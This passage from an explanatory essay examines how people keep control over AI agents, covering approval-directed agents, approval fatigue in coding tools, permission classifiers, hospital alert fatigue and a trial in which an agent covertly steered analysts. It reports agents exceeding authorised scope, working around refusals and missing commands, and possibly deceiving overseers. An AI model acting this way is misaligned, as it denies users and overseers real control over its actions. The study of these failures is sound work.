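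Enoch's answer relies on the example of a patient whose religion, Christian Science, forbids transfusions. The doctor may think the doctrine gives nobody any reason to refuse blood, but still has some reason not to transfuse her, because she would have refused. Her deep commitments matter because they are hers, even if they are mistaken.

Enoch then separates two concerns within autonomy. *Nonalienation* means being able to live by one's own deep commitments, and *sovereignty* means having the last say. Hypothetical consent can sometimes serve nonalienation, but never sovereignty. Enoch's example is a daughter who keeps the salt from her father at dinner out of concern for his health. None of his deep commitments depends on the salt, but if he insists, the decision is his, even if he would agree with her on reflection. Similarly, an assistant that orders a vegetarian meal for a vegetarian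 traveller without being asked acts consistently with the traveller's commitments. But if the traveller has told it to ask before paying, it still has to ask, even if it correctly predicts that they would say yes.

### Approval-directed agents

In 2014 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a design for AI based on hypothetical endorsement. Many researchers expected advanced AI to pursue goals, and worried that a slightly wrong goal could do enormous harm. Christiano's *approval-directed agent* would choose actions in a different way:

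1. It considers the actions open to it.
2. For each action, it predicts how highly a particular person, the overseer, would rate that action after thinking about it at length.
3. It takes the action with the highest expected rating, and then repeats the process.

In *Abstract approval-direction*, a later defence of the idea, Christiano writes this as picking the action *a* that maximises *V*(*a*), which is how good the operator would consider *a* "upon reflection". The agent acts on its prediction of that judgement, so it doesn't have to stop and ask.

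The overseer has to rate actions carefully for this to work. In one of Christiano's examples, an agent is deciding whether to drive over a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and it believes the overseer knows whether the bridge will hold. If the overseer gives the best action 1 and everything else 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so the agent crosses. If the overseer instead gives a safe crossing 1, a detour 0.999 and a collapse 0, crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99, but the agent takes the detour because its rating is now 0.999.

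One worry is that an agent built to win approval might deceive or brainwash the overseer. Christiano replies that the overseer would not approve of the plan to do so. Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, explains this using an analysis by Abram Demski. The agent evaluates its plans by the overseer's current judgement, before any brainwashing, and the overseer would rate this plan badly. The reply is weaker for a real system, which would have to learn from ratings that people actually give. Christiano accepts that such a system might find proposals that distort the judgement of anyone who merely looks at them, which some safety researchers consider a fatal flaw.

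Critics also ask how a person can rate the actions of an agent that knows more than they do. Christiano answers that the overseer needs to know everything the agent knows "and nothing more". If one of two boxes contains a diamond, for example, the overseer can guide the agent by working out which box is more likely to contain it, given the agent's evidence and the time it has to think, without finding out where the diamond actually is. This is far easier than judging whether an entire future would be good, which a goal-directed design might require.

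The overseer still has to learn what the agent knows. Christiano suggests that people could work out their ratings over perhaps a week with the help of other AI systems, and says it is an open question whether that would inform them well enough. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, he described what happens if it does not. An AI proposes a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with an argument about physics that the person cannot understand. The person can approve the design and see how it turns out, or refuse and permanently give up much of what the AI could do.

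Christiano also concedes that nobody has a precise definition of "the user" or "upon reflection". He argues that goal-directed designs have the same problem, and that rating actions requires much less reflection. Another objection is that an agent might need internal goals to predict ratings well. He replies that faulty internal reasoning could not easily lead to bad actions, because those actions would get low ratings.

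Byrnes doubts that Christiano's proposed training method, iterated distillation and amplification (the "IDA" of the title), would work very well, but thinks the approval idea is worth keeping. Two problems raised by Demski remain. A useful system might need billions or trillions of evaluations, so a learned imitation of the overseer would have to make them, and it might judge differently from the person. The imitation would also be unable to judge plans built on concepts the person has never encountered. Byrnes finds a partial precedent in human pride. Someone who admires an honest friend may refuse to trick that friend into thinking they are honest too, because they already imagine the friend disapproving of the trick. Byrnes does not know whether this could lead to a safe design.

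Even if the agent predicted perfectly what the user would endorse, it would have only hypothetical endorsement. Christiano expects an agent to shut down when told to, because the user would rate shutting down highly, but he allows that the user, on reflection, might make exceptions in extreme cases where the AI has good information. Such exceptions could be right for nonalienation, but they conflict with sovereignty and with Carey and Everitt's requirement of obedience, since someone who says "stop" has already decided.

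### Formal and real authority

A person who actually approves each action has a kind of sovereignty that a prediction can't provide. But they can have the last say without determining what happens. The economic model in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over decisions. The paper gives the example of company executives who have formal authority over their divisions' projects but often rubber-stamp them.

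In the model, a principal has the right to choose a project, and a subordinate, called the agent, investigates them. The same structure can describe a person and an AI agent. The projects look identical until someone investigates, and at least one is very bad. With effort, the principal has probability *E* of learning what every project is worth, and otherwise learns nothing. The agent's probability is *e*.

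An informed principal chooses the project she likes best. An uninformed principal accepts the agent's proposal, because the agent's favourite is worth something to her on average and a blind choice could be disastrous. If neither is informed, they do nothing. Suppose *E* = 0.1 and *e* = 0.95:

| Principal | Agent | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | Informed | 9.5% | Principal's choice |
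| Informed | Uninformed | 0.5% | Principal's choice |
| Uninformed | Informed | 85.5% | Agent's proposal, which the principal signs |
| Uninformed | Uninformed | 4.5% | No project |

The principal signs everything that goes ahead, but she determines only 10% of decisions, while the agent determines 85.5%. How much this hurts her depends on how closely their interests match. Aghion and Tirole write her expected payoff as

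*u*<sub>P</sub> = *EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − *g*<sub>P</sub>(*E*)

where *B* is the value to her of her favourite project, *α* is the fraction of that value she can expect from the agent's favourite, and *g*<sub>P</sub>(*E*) is the cost of her own investigation. If *α* is 0.9, she gets about 0.87*B* before that cost. If *α* is 0.5, she gets about 0.53*B*, with exactly the same signatures.

The number of rejections is a poor measure of who has control. In a simple version of the model, *α* is also the probability that both sides prefer the same project. With *α* at 0.9, the principal is informed about one proposal in ten and disagrees with a tenth of those, so she rejects one proposal in a hundred. Someone who approves 99% of proposals may therefore control more than the 1% they reject, because they would also have rejected any other proposal they understood if it had been bad.

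The principal does not have to be lazy to end up here. She gains (1 − *αe*)*B* from a little more information, which is 0.145*B* when *α* is 0.9 and 0.525*B* when *α* is 0.5. The better informed and more trustworthy the agent is, the less she gains by checking. She also checks each project less when she supervises many subordinates or when the decision is urgent. If she trusts the agent enough, her best policy in an urgent case is to approve without looking.

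The agent may also prefer the principal to stay uninformed. Let *β* be the fraction of its own best payoff that the agent can expect when the principal's preferred option is chosen. In the model, the agent gains by helping her investigate only if *β* is greater than *e*. When *e* is 0.95, their interests must be almost perfectly aligned. A company whose booking assistant earns commission on certain fares could be in this position, so a traveller has another reason to want evidence from elsewhere.

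Formal authority is still worth having when its holder knows little about the options. Aghion and Tirole mention a variation in which one of the serious options would lose the principal money and the agent can prove what each option is worth. The principal can then refuse to sign until the agent has ruled out the losing option. Similarly, a traveller who doesn't know which of 400 flights is best can still insist on seeing the airline's cancellation terms before paying.

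Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans applied this line of thought to AI. In their version, the principal is an organisation that decides whether a human worker or an AI system has the final say. Workers who expect the AI to decide have less reason to study the case themselves, a danger that Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) describes as falling asleep at the wheel. According to the summary in *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026), an organisation that wants effort from its workers may withhold authority from an AI that performs better than they do. By the same reasoning, the organisation may not benefit from making the AI as reliable as it could be.

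This affects approvers too, because a person who formally approves every action but whose opinion almost never changes the outcome has little more reason to study the case than someone with no authority. However, one of Aghion and Tirole's main reasons for giving up authority applies poorly to software. Human subordinates investigate less when they expect a boss to overrule them, but a flight-search program searches just as thoroughly when its user often rejects the results. There is little direct evidence about any of this in workplaces that use AI. *From Automation to Augmentation* found only nine pieces in the literature it covered.

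### When the tool knows more than the person

People use these tools largely because the tools provide information they lack, so endorsing every action seems self-defeating. In Aghion and Tirole's formula, a fully informed principal has *E* = 1, so the term containing *e* disappears and the agent's knowledge adds nothing to her payoff. The model also assumes that the effort needed for each further increase in certainty grows without limit as *E* approaches 1.

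But the model treats knowledge as all or nothing, and checking a proposal is often much easier than finding one. Aghion and Tirole themselves note that a principal who waits for the agent's report can build on it. Like the customer of Maes's car mechanic, the traveller can judge the result without having followed the work. They can therefore endorse a flight as meeting their needs, though not as the best of the 400.

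Cases are harder when the person can't check the result. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, considers the view that users should replace their own reasons with the verdict of a reliably superior AI system. The argument is that if the system is right more often than the user, mixing in the user's opinion tends to make the answer worse. If so, asking for the user's judgement on each action would be pointless or harmful.

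Lange rejects the view. Because the system has a good record, users may wrongly assume that it has already used all the information they have. It may also give no indication of uncertainty when it is wrong. And a doctor who abandons their own reasoning for an unexplained diagnosis loses one set of reasons without gaining another. Lange proposes that users treat the AI's output as a strong reason alongside their own. They should defer by default, but hold back or reconsider if the question lies outside the field in which the system has proved reliable, if it shows bias or recurring errors, if a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or if they have evidence that it probably did not use.

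A person can often make these checks without matching the tool's knowledge. The traveller may know nothing about airline pricing but know that the meeting has moved to Friday. Most of the checks, though, concern the tool's reliability rather than the merits of the particular action. An engineer could find that the AI that designed the accelerator has an excellent record and that a second system agrees with it, without knowing why a certain magnet should go where it does. By approving the design, the engineer endorses relying on the AI for this job, but does not endorse the magnet's position in the way that someone who understood it could.

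Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a view that patients' consent can remain valid if they know that they understand the treatment poorly and choose it anyway. They can endorse an operation for its purpose and main risks, and leave details such as the stitches to the surgeon. In that sense, endorsing every action is a coherent ideal, as long as people can learn the consequences they care about with less effort than doing the work themselves. Otherwise, they have to either endorse only their reliance on the tool or go without its help.

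Better knowledge of the facts doesn't settle what the person should want. Plato thought that people should submit to capable rulers as the sick submit to physicians, but modern medical ethics rejects the idea that patients should submit to physicians. The assistant may know much better than the traveller which flights tend to run late, but it's still up to the traveller whether dinner with a friend in Lisbon the night before is worth another £40.

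## What happens when people must approve every action?

Before August 2026, Claude Code by default asked users to approve commands and file changes. In the report announcing auto mode as the new default, Anthropic said that users approved 97% of these permission prompts. But when the agent presented a plan for approval, users rejected 39%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people were careless, because most of the commands a programming agent proposes are routine. Plans also give people more to object to, since a developer is more likely to have strong views about a plan's approach than about a command that lists the files in a folder. The gap between 3% and 39% may mean that people think harder about plans, but it could also mean that more of the plans were bad.

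The users' settings are harder to explain away. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point switched off the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Nearly half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and the rule was often broad enough to let the agent run any Python program.

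### A dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study to find out whether people notice a bad request. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

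The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. The classifier behind auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that the classifier allowed. The remaining 110 commands got past both. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone.

Testers also got worse as sessions went on, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. This is consistent with approval fatigue, although testers who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to approve from the start. Fatigue can't explain most of the failures, because testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session.

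The trial may exaggerate how badly people do. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with no code or data of their own to lose, and may have assumed that nothing in a test could do real harm. They had less reason to read the prompts than a developer whose own database is at stake. But they knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful. The comparison also favours the classifier, which is meant to recognise obviously dangerous commands. Simon Willison, a software developer, agreed on his blog that constant confirmation does not lead to safe behaviour, but pointed out that the classifier still let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

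In a second comparison, Anthropic used real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged, from accounts that allowed this use of their data. An AI model scored how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action that caused it. A severity of 7 out of 10 meant something like deleting rows from a live database. Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained harm of at least that severity that the user had not explicitly requested.

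These users did have something to lose, which answers part of the objection to the trial. But they chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Someone working on a live database, for example, has more reason to keep manual approval on and can also do more damage. The percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how often an ordinary session ends in serious harm.

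### Rules that nobody stated

The trial used commands that almost any reader would recognise as dangerous. Automated review does much worse on actions that are wrong only because they conflict with what a particular user wanted.

Anthropic's earlier engineering post on auto mode had already reported such a weakness. The classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by company staff, but it missed 17% of a small set of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone too far. In most of the misses the engineers examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. The post called auto mode a large improvement for people who had switched off all checks, but "arguably a regression" for those who carefully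 approve every action.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on harder cases. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests for jobs such as restarting services and deleting old files. Each request has a clear goal but is deliberately vague about which items the agent may touch or how much risk is acceptable. In working on these requests, the agent took 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised.

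Some of these actions never reached the classifier. Auto mode let the agent edit files inside the project without a check, and such edits made up more than a third of all actions. When the usual delete command was missing, the agent would edit the file that recorded what existed, with much the same effect. The classifier also did badly on the 160 actions it examined, missing 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocking 31.9% of the legitimate ones.

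In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (November 2026), Yang, Zhou and colleagues ran the same tasks on newer software: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code. The tools' automated checks approved 54%, 93% and 80% of out-of-scope actions respectively. The checks in Codex and Qwen Code even blocked a slightly smaller share of out-of-scope actions than of permitted ones. None of the three tools distinguished between the two kinds of action to a statistically significant degree.

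Yang and colleagues then looked for the reason. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files linked to a range of tickets, without specifying whose files. The benchmark's answer key allows the agent to delete only the user's own. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the check approved the deletion. When the researchers added the missing limit to the request, the check blocked the same action. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules of this kind, which appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. The table shows what happened to those actions and to the legitimate ones when the researchers resubmitted them, first with the original request and then with the limits written out.

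| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved, original request | Same, with limits stated | Legitimate actions blocked, original request | Same, with limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Claude Code's figure for the original requests was 54% in the first run and is 67% here because its check was inconsistent. When run three times on the same 24 actions, the check approved 13, 10 and 16 of them. Using a more capable model for the check did not solve the problem either. With such a model, Codex and Qwen Code approved at least as many out-of-scope actions as before. Claude Code approved fewer, but only because the model refused to give a verdict in the second stage of the check, which the software treats as a block.

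The results are weaker evidence about the classifiers' judgement than the first figures suggest, because nothing could reliably apply a rule it had never received. They do more to undermine the idea that a classifier can replace the user. The person who asked for the deletion may well know that the colleague's files are off limits, and may be the only one who does. But neither study tested people on these tasks, so nobody knows whether a user on the fiftieth prompt of the day would have noticed the colleague's name. The limits in the second test were also complete because they came from the answer key, whereas real users would probably forget some.

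### Acceptable steps with a forbidden result

Even someone who reads every prompt and knows their own rules can approve the wrong thing. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who has an agent reconcile suppliers' invoices. The user wants the results to go to an outside auditor, but as "summary totals only". The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv and, some steps later, asks to send that file to the auditor. The request looks fine because the user has allowed the agent to send email, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. But approving it sends the auditor the raw rows that the user wanted to withhold.

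Hossain and colleagues call this a "cumulative" failure because the problem isn't visible in any single step. To detect it, someone has to connect the attachment to the rows used to build it and to the original instruction. Their design does this with a separate monitor that records where each file came from. When the agent writes a new file, the monitor treats it as possibly containing anything from the sources the agent used. The approval screen then shows the user's original instruction, the exact action, and a sentence on the combined consequence. In the invoice case, the reviewer reads that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor, then decides whether that breaks the instruction.

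Hossain and colleagues tried the design on 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. Each volunteer used one of four screens and judged 12 requests, for a total of 960 decisions. Half of the requests would have broken the user's instructions.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary prompt with a short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
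| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's instructions and a log of all earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts, rather than from how the screen arranged them. Unsafe approvals fell by 22.5 percentage points between the ordinary prompt and the log, and by another 8.3 points when the screen showed the combined consequence. The second reduction is uncertain. After adjusting for differences such as the type of task, Hossain and colleagues estimated it at 7.9 points, with a 95% credible interval from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. Reviewers decided about five seconds faster with the combined consequence than with the log. When the violation depended on a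 chain of several steps, they approved 7 of 30 requests with either screen.

The volunteers who saw the ordinary prompt refused 45% of the unsafe requests, compared with 13.6% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's trial. The tasks were different, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but one would expect a gap in this direction. Hossain's volunteers only had to review requests, half of which were unsafe, while Anthropic's testers were trying to code and met a single dangerous command among many harmless ones. Everyday use of an agent is more like Anthropic's trial, so the 24.2% is probably optimistic.

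Careful review also takes a long time. Suppose an agent needs 300 actions to finish a task. The median review with the best screen took about 33 seconds, so at that rate approving every action would take about 2.8 hours. With the ordinary prompt it would take about 1.4 hours, but the reviewer would let through more than twice the share of unsafe requests. These figures are rough because the total depends on the average time rather than the median, and people might speed up with practice. They also leave out the time needed to return to whatever the prompt interrupted.

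Another problem is that bad requests are rare, so most refusals may be mistakes. Suppose 3 of the 300 actions break the user's instructions. At the rates for the best screen, the reviewer would stop about two of them but would also refuse about 42 of the 297 legitimate actions, so about 19 in 20 refusals would be mistakes. People who kept finding that their refusals were mistaken would probably start approving more of everything, including the actions they should stop.

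### Why people click through

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, distinguish two ways warnings might wear people down. One is overload, which comes from the amount and complexity of the work and the effort of picking out the few warnings that matter. The other is desensitisation, in which people stop reacting to a warning because they have seen it so often. Their study was about doctors, but one of the 18 software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* described both. "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests," this developer said. The developer also recalled worrying about permissions at first, until the requests began to look alike and "I stopped caring".

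Other interviewees talked about time. One said they had three hours to deliver something and read none of it, only testing the result before sending it. Another felt that prompts defeated the purpose of a fast tool "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". These people had noticed what they were giving up, but clicked anyway because they didn't think reading was worth the time.

In a survey that followed the interviews, 107 practitioners answered questions about permissions. Just under half said they read requests carefully, about a fifth said they approve by default, and a third admitted they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate their own diligence. In the smaller study *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read prompts carefully, while 13 used "Always Allow" just to get rid of them, which also granted permission for the future.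 *Let the Agent Do It?* therefore advises designers not to treat repeated approvals as evidence of what a user wants.

About three quarters of the practitioners said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and nearly two thirds said they do so for unexpected requests. This is a sensible way to ration attention, but it works only if the prompt shows what kind of action is being requested. Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, reviewed the designs in use and found that most approval prompts show a raw command on a single line. Some contain only the question "Allow this action?", which leaves the user "essentially guessing".

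Refusing can also seem pointless, which gives people less reason to read the next prompt. One interviewee had turned down several requests from an agent that was supposed to ask first. After a while the agent stopped asking and carried on another way, and the interviewee could not tell whether the new approach complied with the refusals.

For *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of agents that misused their access to files or had flaws that could let them do so. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the cases. In 80, the user had set the agent to run without asking, and in 31, the approval prompt gave the user too little information to judge the action. Some cases involved both problems. In one case with an inadequate prompt, the agent asked to run "python3 setup.py",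 a routine command for installing software. Approving it let the agent run whatever code was in the script.

In most of the 105 cases, the person had turned the prompts off, so they had no prompt to misjudge. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to the prompts, since people who left them on had to answer hundreds in a session. Public reports can't show how often approval works, because people rarely post about a prompt that prevented an accident. But the reports suggest that asking too often can protect people less than asking occasionally, if it leads them to turn the prompts off.

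In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) compared five commercial agents and found that the only alternative to frequent prompts was often an automated reviewer that users had little or no control over. Many people still want to be asked. About a fifth of the practitioners in the survey refuse to give blanket permission. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) let people set rules in advance, and they chose "ask" for most of the rules.

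### Alerts in hospitals

Hospitals have a longer record of the same problem. When a doctor prescribes a drug, the software may warn about an allergy, the dose or a dangerous interaction with another drug. The doctor can change the prescription or override the warning. These warnings appear only when the software detects a possible problem, while permission prompts appear whether or not anything looks wrong. Doctors therefore have more reason to pay attention than someone approving an agent's routine commands.

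Clinicians override most drug-interaction alerts. Across 34 studies from Asia, Europe, the United States and the United Kingdom, the override rate ranged from 55% to 98%.

Like the 97% approval rate in Claude Code, these rates alone don't show that anyone made a mistake, because many of the warnings are wrong or trivial. Schneider, Punjani and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research*, note that many alerts for drugs that can disturb the heart's rhythm rest on theoretical or very low-quality data. But false alarms can turn overriding into a habit. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026), which reports that override rates can exceed 90%, warns that doctors then miss the alerts that could have prevented harm.

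Doctors do respond to some warnings. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined 2,361 alerts about patients whose genes make them slower to break down certain common painkillers. Doctors overrode 882 of these, or 37%. They overrode 60% of the alerts for patients with a record of taking such a painkiller before, but only 37 of 949, or about 4%, for patients without one. They seem to have used what they knew about the patient, such as whether an earlier course of the drug had caused trouble. They also did not become noticeably less responsive over time. The override rate stayed between 34% and 40% every year from 2020 to 2024, which suggests that fatigue is not inevitable when alerts are specific and fairly rare.

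Another hospital sorted its prescription alerts into three levels. In *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, mandatory alerts stopped 96.91% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54.2%, and reminders stopped 0.99%. These figures don't measure attention alone, because the levels covered different problems and a mandatory alert presumably makes it harder for a doctor to proceed. But prescribers disregarded nearly all of the 52,146 reminders the software issued.

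An alert's timing matters as well as its content. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), staff described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart. One explained, "I intend to view their chart with a very specific goal", and the alert was about something else. A developer is in much the same position when an agent interrupts a bug fix to ask about an unrelated file. Some of the staff with the least useful alerts reported little fatigue, because they had stopped relying on the alerts altogether.

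## When a person decides with a tool, whose decision is it?

Much of experts' work with AI agents involves few approvals. An analyst, for example, has the agent write the code and run the calculations, but chooses what to measure and recommend. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that experts who work this way "still make the decisions that matter". If they do, they avoid most of the problems with permission prompts, because they exercise judgement themselves instead of inspecting the agent's. A randomised trial from October 2026 tested this assumption.

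### A coin flip behind every choice

For *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026) recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what difference an intervention makes. Each analyst worked with Claude Code for about an hour on data from Greenfields, a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised an advisory service. About 40% of its members had joined the service, and the board wanted to know whether to extend it to every farm or discontinue it. The board would extend the service if it raised productivity by about 3% to 4%.

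The board had not defined productivity, and the analysts had three other choices to make before they could estimate the gain.

| Choice | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Crop yield per dollar of operating costs |
| Method of comparison | Compare changes over time | Compare farms directly, adjusting for other differences |
| Farms covered | Only those that had joined | The whole membership |
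| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Bigger producers count more |

Both options were defensible each time. But as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng) explained in *现实版“思想钢印”！* (2026), each choice could move the estimate by several percentage points, enough to take it across the board's threshold.

For each analyst, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour on each choice, and another determined which final recommendation it would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for its assigned side, and to change its mind if the data clearly contradicted that side. The analysts did not know about the coin flips.

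On the four analytical choices, analysts ended up on the agent's side 86% of the time, compared with about half the time if it had no influence. An agent that favoured an option therefore made analysts 72 percentage points more likely to choose it than an agent that favoured the alternative. When the agent disagreed with analysts who had already taken a side, they switched 60% of the time. The switching rate was 53 points lower when the agent agreed.

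More often, the analysts had not stated a view for the agent to overturn. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial, reports that the agent put its side first on 77% of the choices. On 39% of them, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives, and the agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other option.

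The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. Its lean shifted the recommendation by an estimated 17 points, which was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.069). But the coin flips for the four earlier choices predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or discontinue the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. Herdağdelen and colleagues label this analysis exploratory, but it fits how the task worked. An analyst could disregard the agent's opinion of the service and still reach the recommendation it favoured, because the agent had already influenced the estimate.

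Afterwards, the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. According to KIberblick, no analyst suspected that someone had assigned the agent's positions, and those who always followed the agent were as confident in their recommendation as the rest.

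The 52% is less damning than it looks, because it refers to the recommendation, where the agent's direct influence was weakest, and nearly half the analysts did not claim the recommendation as mainly their own. The 15% doesn't prove that the analysts were unaware of the agent's influence either. They were explaining why an option was right, and a good reason for measuring yield per hectare is good whoever thought of it first. But a board member who read those answers would have had little idea that an agent was involved. Turner (2026) concludes in *AI advice and expert judgment* that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence.

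People can misjudge what influenced them even when no AI is involved. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with altered prices. The agents averaged seven to nine years of experience, yet the listed price affected their valuations as much as it affected undergraduates' valuations. The students admitted this, but most of the agents denied it and credited the neighbourhood, the property's features or their professional judgement. Psychologists call the effect anchoring, and KIberblick suggests that it also explains the Greenfields result. The trial can't show whether it does, because no group of analysts heard the same one-sided case from a human colleague.

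The trial has other limits. It used a single task with synthetic data, and the analysts knew the statistical methods but were new to farming. Nearly a third had at most two years of professional experience in analysis. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. Most importantly, they told the agent to take sides, and an ordinary agent may argue less persistently. But an ordinary agent also favors particular choices. When the researchers assigned the agent no positions, it made the same five choices in 91% of runs.

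### Speed and errors without the agent

The researchers recruited 61 analysts, 11 of whom chose to work without AI. Ifeng's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that 55% of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws in the method or the code, compared with 6% of those done with the AI agent. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 minutes with the agent.

These figures do not come from a randomised comparison, so people who turn down an AI agent may differ from those who accept one in skill, habits or patience, and the 55% is only six of 11 people. The gap in errors is still large enough to matter when judging independence. A bug that nobody chose can push an estimate across the board's threshold as easily as a coin flip can. An analyst who works alone to keep control of the decision may therefore have it determined by a bug instead.

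*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma et al., 2026) describes a smaller study in which 20 professionals used the same agent for a data-science test that a large American company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more to the agent completed more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts were more often willing to leave the test unfinished so that they could break the task into parts and check what the agent produced.

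In the Greenfields trial, by contrast, research experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI made no reliable difference to how much the agent influenced people. A sample of 50 could easily miss a moderate difference. There is also reason to expect expertise to help less in this trial. Experts can find an invalid calculation by looking for mistakes, but checking the agent's work here would have found nothing wrong, because neither way of measuring productivity was a mistake.

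### Does an honest argument take away control?

The experiment's design is hard to reconcile with subliminal manipulation, though Ifeng quotes Alex Imas, a researcher at Google DeepMind, describing the result as a classic case of it. The agent argued openly, in writing, with people trained to judge such arguments, and they were free to reject its proposals. The researchers concealed only that a coin flip had decided which side the agent argued, and that doesn't make an argument for measuring yield per hectare any better or worse.

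People who listen to a good argument and act on it are normally using their judgement. An analyst with no previous opinion about farm productivity has to get a reason from somewhere, and without the tool might have taken it from a textbook or a colleague. The analysts could also set limits, refuse a suggestion, change a result or stop the work, so they had plenty of control under most parts of the working definition of user control.

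Analysts mostly accepted whichever case they heard. If they had weighed the two options against each other, the coin should have mattered much less. Their choices seem to have depended on hearing one side, so "seeing", the part of user control that includes finding out what a tool has left out, was weak. The analysts were also partly to blame for this, because they understood both statistical methods well enough to ask for the opposing case or work it out themselves.

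The trial did not test whether participants would have kept their choices if they had heard the best case for the other option before submitting their reports, so it does not show whether they lost control. If most would have kept their choices, the agent's arguments had given them reasons they could stand by. If many would have switched, those participants had accepted a choice they would not have held on reflection.

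A third possibility is that the two options were so evenly balanced that an informed analyst would have had no preference. The analyst would then lose nothing by letting the agent decide, but the farmers might. A farm that gets high yields by spending heavily does well on yield per hectare but poorly on yield per dollar. Which measure matters more depends on the cooperative's aims, so neither the agent nor the analyst was the right one to choose. The best response was probably to ask the board.

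In ordinary use, an agent's lean toward one option comes from its training and instructions rather than a coin flip. In *Doing AI*, Meyer (2024) argues that decision support always contains a series of human decisions, including whether to build the system, which data to use and what period the data should cover. Some of what looks like the machine's share of a decision therefore belongs to people the user never meets. Those people may not have intended the result. For example, an agent could consistently favor yield per hectare even if no one at Anthropic had considered farming.

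That consistency matters more as more people use the same agent. An opinionated colleague might influence one team, but other teams have colleagues with different opinions. If a hundred teams consult a single model that nearly always makes the same choices, their reports will tend to agree, and a reader could mistake the agreement for a hundred independent confirmations. Ifeng reports that the researchers warned of such a false consensus, including in AI safety reviews. Even if each analyst had good reasons for the choice, the group would lose the variety that makes a second opinion useful.

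### When the advice is bad

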